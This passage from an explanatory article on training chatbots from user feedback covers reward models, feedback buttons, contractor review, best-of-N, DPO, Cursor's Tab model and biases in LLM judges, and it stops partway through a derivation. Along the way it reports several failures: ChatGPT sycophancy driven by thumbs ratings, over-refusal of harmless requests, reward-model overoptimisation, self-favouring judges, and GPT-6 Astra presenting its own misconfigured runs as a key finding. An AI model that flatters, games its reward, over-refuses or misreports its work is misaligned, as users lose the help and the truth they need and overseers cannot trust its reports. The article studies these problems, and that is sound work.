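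| Without the 572 corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the relabelled neutral messages | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the corrections, the reward model scored answering above refusing for almost every harmless request and for most harmful ones too. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to comply with dangerous requests. Removing the corrections made little difference on most other subjects. Accuracy on mathematics and coding, for example, fell by about one point.

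The corrections also made the reward model wrongly favour refusing 28% of harmless requests, compared with 3% without them. This is better than rewarding dangerous answers, but a chatbot trained on these scores could become too cautious. Removing the relabelled neutral messages also changed both figures considerably, even though those messages had no obvious connection with safety. Peng and colleagues conclude that the boundary between answering and refusing is fragile and needs more work.

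Users complained about proper and improper refusals alike, so their complaints alone couldn't separate the two. Instead, gpt-oss-120b classified which complaints were justified. Users' reactions can reveal a lot about helpfulness, but for this part of appropriateness the developers needed a separate rule about what the chatbot should refuse.

### Frequent feedback, misleading praise

Liu and colleagues found far more feedback than Peng and colleagues did. In the conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. From the fifth message onwards, 85 of the 86 WildChat messages they labelled contained it.

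Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues count a request for a missing detail as negative feedback, whereas the WildReward team told its model to choose neutral unless the evidence was strong. The samples also differ. Liu and colleagues labelled only 34 conversations from WildChat. The rest were LMSYS conversations in which earlier researchers had already found feedback, and LMSYS users were mostly trying out and comparing models. Long conversations may also contain more complaints because people keep talking when their problem isn't solved.

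Praise was rare in both studies, and it could be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the conversations, they found users praising the chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its own rules. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were of slightly higher quality than average, so praise may be more trustworthy when people use a chatbot for everyday work.

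Refusals caused few of the complaints. They made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before a complaint than elsewhere. Most complaints were about poor answers. This is consistent with WildReward, which found few unjustified complaints, although those few had a large effect on training.

### Learning from what users asked for

Users who complain often explain how to fix the response, and reducing the complaint to a low score discards that information. To test whether keeping it helps, Liu and colleagues collected 20,000 conversations in which a user seemed dissatisfied. They had GPT-4o-mini write better responses to the original requests, giving it the user's complaint as well as the request in one version and only the request in the other. They then fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new responses.

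Vicuna and Mistral were trained on responses to WildChat requests that had left users dissatisfied. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, Vicuna scored 6.86 out of 10 when the responses took the users' complaints into account and 6.38 when they did not. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users, taking the complaints into account lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. Both models did better on WildBench when they were trained on responses to randomly chosen requests than with either version of the responses to dissatisfied users.

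Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. This may help with a vague question, but it can hurt when the user has given precise instructions. Labelling errors may also be partly responsible, because the researchers relied on GPT-4o-mini to find the dissatisfied users, and it often mislabelled messages in their own tests.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports more consistent gains from its way of training on follow-up messages, which works on each word of the response. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word. The training signal for each word measures how far the complaint changes that word's probability:

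log P(word | conversation, complaint) − log P(word | conversation).

The unwanted explanation becomes less probable once the model is given the complaint, so its words get negative values and training discourages them. Training need not discourage the "YES" as well. If the user's next message has nothing to do with the response, the probabilities should hardly change and the model learns little from that message, so there is no need to sort the messages first.

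The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding questions. The two studies used different models and tests, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from the method. They suggest that the content of complaints is useful if training can target the part of the response that caused them.

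### What people think the buttons are for

Buttons save developers from having to interpret messages, if users understand what the buttons mean. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a project with the online marketplace eBay, which funded two of the researchers and employs the other two. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, asked 24 eBay staff to assess a selection of feedback tools, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. The researchers from outside eBay ran the user tests.

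Eight of the 40 products had no way to give feedback on the AI. The others almost always asked what had gone wrong, but they asked about good responses less often or in less detail.

Users readily pressed thumbs-down for an unhelpful or irrelevant response. When the researchers described something more serious, such as harmful content, some users ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. A developer who counts only thumbs-down ratings could therefore miss some of the worst responses. Users also disagreed about whether they were rating the response or the whole feature. If someone presses thumbs-down because they don't want an AI assistant at all, the rating doesn't measure the quality of the response.

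Lists of reasons confused both staff and users. Staff found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and users mostly took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous. Users who chose "stereotyping or bias" also chose "offensive or inappropriate", so the separate categories added little. The number of complaints in each category depends partly on its wording.

Frik and colleagues recommend putting visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below a response, followed by six to eight short reasons and a comment box. Users should be able to choose several reasons or none, because people who think they must explain their vote may leave without submitting it. The researchers also recommend keeping categories for bias and harm even if people seldom use them. The study had 13 users, all eBay customers aged 36 to 70, so it can identify misunderstandings but not show how common they are.

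Even a well-designed feedback button collects the views of only a minority of users, as NVIDIA's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons did, and Meta has found biases in the signals from its own users. Ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour. As Frik and colleagues note, OpenAI reported in 2025 that a training signal based partly on thumbs ratings had contributed to sycophancy in ChatGPT, which flattered users at the expense of the truth.

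### Who reads the conversations

People who click thumbs up or down may not realise how much information they are sending. Most of the tools that Frik and colleagues examined closely didn't explain who would see the feedback or how the company would use it. Some products showed the privacy notice only after the user had submitted a rating. Many of the 13 users expected the company to receive the conversation along with their rating, but only two mentioned that it might also receive information they hadn't entered, such as their location or purchase history.

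Companies also have people read conversations that users never rated. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies. The contractors were training the chatbot, among other things, to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Someone who worked with the conversations told Cox that users probably didn't know people were reading them.

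The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses a model to remove personal information before they read the conversations. The company acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. This context could help a reviewer judge whether a response suited the user, but it also makes the user easier to identify. Contractors reviewing conversations for Meta had already described a similar problem, saying they saw personal details, including users' real names (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

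Companies ask for permission in different ways. OpenAI says it uses feedback from users whose data settings allow it and separates conversations from accounts before using them to improve its models. According to Constantin, Anthropic reviews conversations from users who have turned on the relevant setting, and Google's Gemini shows a notice that people review some saved chats. When Cox asked OpenAI where it told users about human review, the company didn't answer before publication and later pointed to a help page.

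In Europe, removing names from conversations may not free a company from its duty to inform users. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not a later recipient could identify them. On Constantin's reading, OpenAI therefore had to tell users at the start, even if no contractor could identify them. The case concerned an EU banking agency, so applying it to chatbot logs is an interpretation.

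Users can keep new conversations out of training by turning off OpenAI's setting for improving its models, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that this doesn't remove earlier conversations that were already eligible.

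## How are scores turned into changes in the chatbot?

Scores change a chatbot only when developers use them in training, and the training method determines what kind of score they need. Rejection sampling needs a number for each of several responses to the same message. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs preference pairs, and policy-gradient reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response the current model gives. Several newer methods start from the user's next message instead of a score.

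### Imitating the best responses

In rejection sampling, a model learns to imitate its own best responses. As Lambert describes it, developers choose a set of prompts, have the current model write several responses to each, score every response with a reward model, and fine-tune the current model on the highest-scoring responses. They typically generate 10 to 30 responses per prompt, with enough randomness in word choice that the responses differ.

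Developers also have to decide whether to keep the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. In Lambert's example, a model writes four responses to each of five prompts, and the highest scores for each prompt are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives five training examples, including the one that scored 0.6. Keeping the five best responses overall adds a second response to the third prompt and drops the fifth prompt, so the model isn't trained on the prompt it handles worst.

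Rejection sampling is easy to run because the last step is ordinary fine-tuning, but the model is trained only on good responses, so it gets no direct evidence about what to avoid. Lambert suggests comparing the result with a copy of the model fine-tuned on randomly chosen responses. If the copy does just as well, the reward model isn't helping. Xu and colleagues trained a chatbot on its own top-ranked replies and found that higher scores for single responses may not make conversations better.

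Developers can also use the scores without fine-tuning the model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to each user message, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Answering each message therefore takes more computation.

### How noise inflates the winner's score

The response with the highest score is usually worse than its score suggests, because part of that score may be luck. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The standard deviation of the scores is then √2 times that of quality. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of eight scores is on average about 1.42 × 1.41 = 2.0 standard deviations of quality above the mean.

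Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of that gain is real. The expected share is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

which is one half when the variances are equal. The chosen response is therefore only about 1.0 standard deviation better than average. The table applies the same calculation to other numbers of responses, with all gains in standard deviations of quality.

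| Responses to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in true quality | Gain if scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.42 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

A developer who used the same scores to measure the improvement from selection would estimate it at twice its actual size. Under these assumptions, choosing from more responses still always helps.

With real reward models, choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set can eventually give worse results. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges because they needed far more judgements than people could supply. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then used these to choose among more and more responses. The large model's score for the chosen responses first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Independent, normally distributed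 errors in the smaller models' scores can't produce such a fall. One possible cause is that a reward model greatly overrates some rare kind of response, which becomes more likely to turn up as the number of candidates grows.

The researchers described the rise and fall with the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *R* is the gain in true reward, α and β are constants fitted to the data, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of different responses have moved from those of the original model. For the best of *n* responses it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.2 for the best of 8 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning also produced a rise and a fall, but at much larger divergences.

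More data helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

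σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true reward, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. With few comparisons, optimising harder can't raise this ceiling and risks over-optimisation. With little optimisation, extra comparisons go to waste.

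To test this, the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion weights as the true reward and trained small reward models on *M* of its comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000. They recorded the highest true reward each small model could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest model, the square root of log *M* explained 99% of the variation in that reward, compared with 57% for *M* itself. Plain log *M* did about as well as the square root. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log *M* by only about 40%. The pattern also held when the researchers made a third of the labels wrong. Neither study used human judges, and people's errors may be less regular than the noise added here.

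### Direct preference optimisation

DPO trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a message *x* with a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, it compares the probabilities π that the model now gives to the responses with the probabilities π₀ that a frozen copy from before training gives them:

*m* = β [log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))].

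Training minimises the loss *L* = −log σ(*m*), where σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the preferred response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, *m* rises to log 4, σ(*m*) rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(*m*), which falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in this example, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

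The formula comes from the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a reward model, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is there to limit over-optimisation, although in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had the same effect as stopping training early. For a reward *r*, the model that best meets this goal has the probabilities

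π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) e^(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute *Z*, because it is a sum over every possible response. But solving the equation for the reward gives

*r*(*x*,*y*) = β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

Two responses to the same message have the same *Z*, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. The difference, *m*, depends only on probabilities that the model can compute, so the chatbot's own probabilities take the place of a reward model.

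This shortcut works only for pairs of responses. As *GIFT* (2025) points out, DPO can't use a rating of a single response, because nothing then cancels *Z*. To use a log of thumbs-down responses in DPO, a developer needs to pair each one with a better response to the same message.

DPO has other weaknesses. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so if the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the loss is again 0.22. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall during training. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may never have been compared. Basic DPO also doesn't distinguish strong preferences from slight ones, although people often reverse their slight preferences when asked again.

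Researchers disagree about how much it matters which model wrote the pairs. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, found in 2024 that some responses should come from the model being trained. The teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 later took the preferred responses from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small one, on the theory that a clear difference in quality matters more than which model wrote them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a compromise in which the model that writes the responses is updated every *s* steps to match the one being trained. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning has slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons, but considers the choice of data far more important than the choice of method.

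### Policy gradients and Cursor's Tab model

Policy-gradient methods adjust a model using rewards for its own actions. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab isn't a chatbot, but it's a good example of this kind of training because it handles over 400 million requests a day and gets a clear reaction to nearly every suggestion. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trains the model on those reactions.

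Cursor wanted to show fewer unwanted suggestions, which distract programmers. One solution is to filter suggestions with a separate model. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, reportedly used a small model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained its Tab model not to make a suggestion when the suggestion was unlikely to be right.

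In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The average is positive only when the chance is above 25%. Developers who want a different threshold *t* can set the rewards to 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection. The model never has to state its estimate of *p*, since training reinforces whichever choice has the higher average reward. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether further suggestions are possible elsewhere in the code.

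To turn rewards into changes in the weights, Cursor relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇*J* = E[*R*(*s*,*a*) ∇log π(*a*|*s*)].

Here *J* is the average reward, *s* is the situation (the state of the user's code), *a* is the model's action, and *R* is the reward that follows. The term ∇log π(*a*|*s*) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of that action. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction and a negative reward moves them the opposite way, with larger rewards moving them further. Averaging these changes over many logged suggestions estimates how to raise the average reward.

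The E in the formula is an average over the current model's actions. Once an update changes the model, the old log contains the previous model's actions, so estimates based on it are no longer reliable. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round. A chatbot with less traffic, or with few clear reactions, would take far longer to collect enough data. Its developers can get scores for the current model much faster by having a reward model score new responses, but then the chatbot also learns from the reward model's errors.

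The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the missing suggestions were ones programmers would have rejected, as Cursor intended. The figures don't show whether the accepted code was any good, because a suggestion still counts as a success if the programmer deletes it a minute after accepting it.

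### Rewriting the response in light of a complaint

Chatbot users have no key to press to accept a response, but their next message often explains what was wrong with it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* uses these messages to make preference pairs for DPO. In the paper, GPT-4o classified 26.5% of user messages from WildChat as repeated requests with added feedback, and only 1.25% as praise.

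The researchers first replaced the logged ChatGPT responses with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B, the model being trained, so some complaints may not fit the responses they are paired with. For each renewed attempt, Llama then revised its earlier response using the user's message. The revision became the preferred response and the original the rejected one. A language model also summarised each user's preferences from their past conversations, and Llama received this summary during training.

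For the many requests that have no useful follow-up, the researchers used a reward model that took the user's description into account. Llama wrote 64 responses to each request, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair.

The researchers tested the results on later conversations from 100 users. They used OpenAI's o3 model to judge whether each user would prefer the new response or ChatGPT's original one.

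| How Llama was trained | Comparisons won against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the complaint | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignored the user's history | 47.9% |
| Rewards fitted to the user's history | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from preference training in general, since the versions without complaints or histories also gained about 14 or 15 points. Complaints added 5.7 points and histories added 3.4. In a study, ten people preferred the two personalised models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but they didn't compare the personalised models with the versions that lacked the users' input.

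The rewrites also needed filtering. The researchers discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored lower than the original, along with other low-quality examples. Training on the rewrites gained 23.4 points in the user-based test with this filter and 2.5 points without it.

A separate experiment with mathematics suggests that feedback can help even when it doesn't explain how to fix a mistake. Simulated users only pointed out where a mistake was in each of 10,000 faulty solutions. After training on the rewritten solutions, Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

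### Learning from a copy that has seen the next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* skips the rewriting step. Its training signal comes from a copy of the model that is also given the user's next message. The method is a form of policy gradient in which each word of the response has its own reward.

The method's modest gains on standard tests came from 14,000 conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B improved by 1.4 points instead of 2.6 on AlpacaEval, the test of general response quality. Its score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

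To check whether the models were simply learning to copy the logged responses, the researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate them. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas their own method had raised it. Many of the logged responses came from an older, weaker model, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so fine-tuning on raw logs could easily make a good model worse.

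The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a test with simulated users, Qwen3-4B learned to write summaries for a user who liked them short, casual and suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. The researchers warn that this flexibility is risky because the method doesn't distinguish honest corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

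### Different updates for different kinds of feedback

Users often put several kinds of feedback into one message, and not all of it should change how the chatbot responds to other users. A user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy from the kitchen, and request a poem about something else. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split each message into parts and sort them into three categories. A "Fix" is something any valid response to the original request would need, such as the correct fact. A "Spec" is a reasonable preference that only some responses need to meet, such as the kitchen analogy. Anything that gives no reliable guidance for the original request, such as the poem, is "Null". In logs of real conversations, about 19% of the feedback for one of the two models tested was Fix, 43% was Spec and 38% was Null.

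SLIFT trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. The Generalist learns from the Fixes, using a version of the method in which a copy of the model sees the feedback. It writes the first response to every message. The Specialist learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's response, then either leaves the response alone or describes what to change, in which case the Generalist makes the revision. The Null parts produce no update.

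Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on MemoryBench, which collects feedback from simulated users and then tests the trained model on new requests. Higher scores are better.

| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Imitating improved responses | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Learning from a copy that has seen the whole message | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
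| SLIFT, both adapters | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Sorting the feedback into Fixes and Specs seems to help. Training the Generalist on both, without a Specialist, lowered Ministral's score from 53.2 to 51.1. The Specialist also needed examples of responses that required no change, so that it could learn when to leave a response alone. Without those examples, Ministral's score for following precise instructions fell from 69.7 to 57.6. In normal use, the Specialist changed fewer than a fifth of the responses in every test.

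### Deciding which feedback to trust

Feedback that differs greatly from what the model would have predicted may contain knowledge the model lacks, or it may be a mistake or one person's odd preference. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model improving itself has no sure way to tell these apart. The paper's system, UNO, therefore treats such feedback more cautiously.

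UNO has a language model turn each user's feedback into rules. If a user complains that a news story about a research paper is too technical, the rules might be to use plain language and emphasise the paper's effect on society. The model rewrites its response to follow these rules, and the original and rewritten responses form a preference pair. UNO then groups similar requests and rules and has the model predict the rules for each request without seeing the feedback. If the predictions are close to the real rules, the feedback probably refines something the model has already learned, and UNO trains an adapter on the group's pairs, mainly with DPO. It keeps the adapter only if an LLM judge finds that its responses follow the users' rules better than the original model's.

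If the guesses are far off, or the adapter fails this check, UNO instead trains a critic to predict what users would complain about. When a similar request arrives, the original model writes a draft, the critic comments on it, and the model revises it. If the critic has learned something wrong, it can make the revision worse, but it can't change the model that writes the draft. The extra steps make the system 1.5 to 1.8 times slower on average.

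In a different MemoryBench setup, whose scores aren't comparable with SLIFT's, ordinary training on UNO's preference pairs helped one model and harmed another. On tasks with long inputs and short answers, Microsoft's phi-4 scored 46.5 without training, 32.6 after DPO, 39.0 after imitating the preferred responses and 52.6 with UNO. On tasks with short inputs and short answers, imitation raised Qwen3-8B's score from 72.4 to 75.0, while UNO raised it to 76.3. A developer who doesn't test each update may not notice that training has made a model worse.

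SLIFT and UNO share several authors with MemoryBench, whose simulated users give unusually good feedback. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and possible to act on. The feedback met all three criteria for 97.0% of MemoryBench tasks but only 50.4% of tasks from real conversations. Training Ministral with SLIFT on real feedback raised its score for following precise instructions by 3.8 points. On new requests from real users, its win rate against the original logged responses rose by only 1.1 points.

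## What goes wrong when a model scores its own conversations?

UNO keeps an adapter only if an LLM judge finds that it follows users' rules better, and OpenAI's o3 supplied the win rates for the Llama models that learned from complaints. Both results depend on the judge's accuracy. Having the chatbot score its own responses makes the loop cheaper still, but its blind spots can then affect both the scores and the responses.

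The judge may be a different model from the chatbot, in which case the two may have different faults. It may be a frozen copy of the chatbot, with the preferences the chatbot had when training began. Or the chatbot may judge itself throughout training, so that each update also changes the judge. Researchers have seen the chatbot and judge both improve and go wrong together in this last setup.

### How an LLM judge works

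An LLM judge's prompt contains instructions, the conversation, one or more responses to assess, and usually a rubric. It also specifies the form of the verdict, such as a score out of 5 or the letter of the better response.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a prompt that tells the model to score a response by adding up points. A response earns one point for containing some relevant information, a second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering its basic elements. The fourth point is for a clear, comprehensive answer from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for an expert, engaging answer with nothing superfluous. None of the five points depends directly on whether the response is true. The model writes a short justification and then gives the total. Totals vary between attempts, so the researchers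 averaged three scores for each response.

How well a model judges a whole conversation also depends on which part of it the model reads. Elizabeth and colleagues gave models the full text, a summary, or only the beginning or end. This choice affected agreement with human ratings slightly more than the choice of model did. Even the best combinations agreed only modestly with people, though all the models were small, with fewer than 13 billion weights.

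Developers put up with these problems because model judges are fast and cheap. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 responses, or about four cents each. They estimate that having three human annotators score each response would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

Large models used as judges also agree with people fairly well. Zheng and colleagues, who popularised LLM judges in 2023, found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 80–85% of comparisons, according to figures cited by Yang and colleagues. People agreed with one another on 81–82%. On that evidence, GPT-4 was about as good as another human rater.

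But an average level of agreement doesn't show what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Random mistakes reduce the benefit of choosing the best of several responses, as in the best-of-eight calculation, but they don't push a chatbot in any particular direction. A judge with a consistent bias repeats the same mistake, and training can teach the chatbot to produce the kind of responses that bias favors.

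### Order and length

A judge comparing two responses may prefer one because of where it appears. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two versions of a model, showing it every pair of responses in both orders and counting a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. One version won 30.5% of the comparisons, the other won 30.9%, and the remaining 39% were ties. Reversing the order apparently changed GPT-4's verdict quite often when the responses were similar in quality.

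Newer models vary enormously in how much the order of the responses affects their choice. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of responses of roughly equal quality. For pairs written by two other models, they picked one response as the target and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. A judge that ignored order would do this about half the time, because it could rate either response higher. A judge that chose at random would do it a quarter of the time, and one that always chose the first response would never do it.

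Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the target response in both orders 42.2% of the time. If it chose the other response as consistently, it made the same choice in both orders for about 84% of pairs. The equivalent figure is 54% for Llama 3.3 70B and only about 1% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which seems to have chosen almost entirely by position. Pairs of equal quality are the hardest case, and order should matter less when one response is clearly better.

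The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair of responses in both orders and keep only the pairs where its verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judgments, and with a judge like Llama 3.2 3B it leaves almost nothing to train on. It also doesn't correct for bias toward a particular length or style, because swapping the order changes neither.

Judges tend to prefer longer responses, even when the extra text adds nothing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges preferred wordy responses and a particular emotional tone. Developers can limit the effect of length when they choose training examples. Meta, for example, filters out pairs that differ greatly in length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that after four rounds of training on a model's own scores, with a control for length, the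 average response was only 6% longer than the starting model's.

### Preference for its own writing

Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that LLM judges can recognise their own text and tend to choose it. This tendency is hard to interpret. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may choose its own response because that response is better. A strong model that compares its responses with a weak model's should choose its own most of the time.

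Yang and colleagues therefore compared only answers of about the same quality. Their 20 models each answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it chose the answer designated as the target in pairs written by other models.

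| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Chose the target in both orders, other models' answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

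Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference, so a developer can't assume that a model will favour its own. A model with almost no bias isn't necessarily a good judge, since Llama 3.2 3B was even-handed only because it hardly responded to the content. More capable models weren't reliably less biased.

The measurement depends on the two models that decided which answers were equally good, and their scores correlated at only 0.66. Three experts also sorted 1,000 responses into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. That agreement is respectable because the researchers had deliberately picked close cases, but some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal.

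The subtraction Yang and colleagues use probably doesn't remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, though they also argue that it does. If a judge prefers long answers, it will choose the target when it is longer and reject it when it is shorter, so the baseline stays near half. But if the judge's own answers are usually long, it will choose them more often, and the method will count this as self-preference. The results therefore don't show whether LongCat recognises its own writing or just prefers the style it writes in. This hardly matters for a scoring loop, because training on the verdicts would reinforce the style in both cases.

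A model may also overrate its own work because it misses the flaws. Even the newest models leave flaws to miss. Epoch AI, a research group, gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that can't detect such a flaw in its own work has no basis for scoring a human version without the flaw higher.

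A developer can reduce self-preference by choosing a judge from a different model family, though the new judge will have its own biases. Yang and colleagues also had judges choose the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then used the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% among the models with a strong bias. The prompt change is useful, but more than two-thirds of the bias remained, so it doesn't replace checking the judge's choices against people's.

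### How a small preference grows

A judge's slight preference for a style can have a large effect if developers repeatedly train the chatbot on the judge's verdicts. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's responses are flattering. The judge compares random pairs of responses that are otherwise equal. When only one response is flattering, the judge picks it 60% of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to reproduce the mix of styles among the winning responses.

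If *p* is the share of flattering responses and *b* is the judge's preference for them, the share among the winners is

*p*′ = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*b*.

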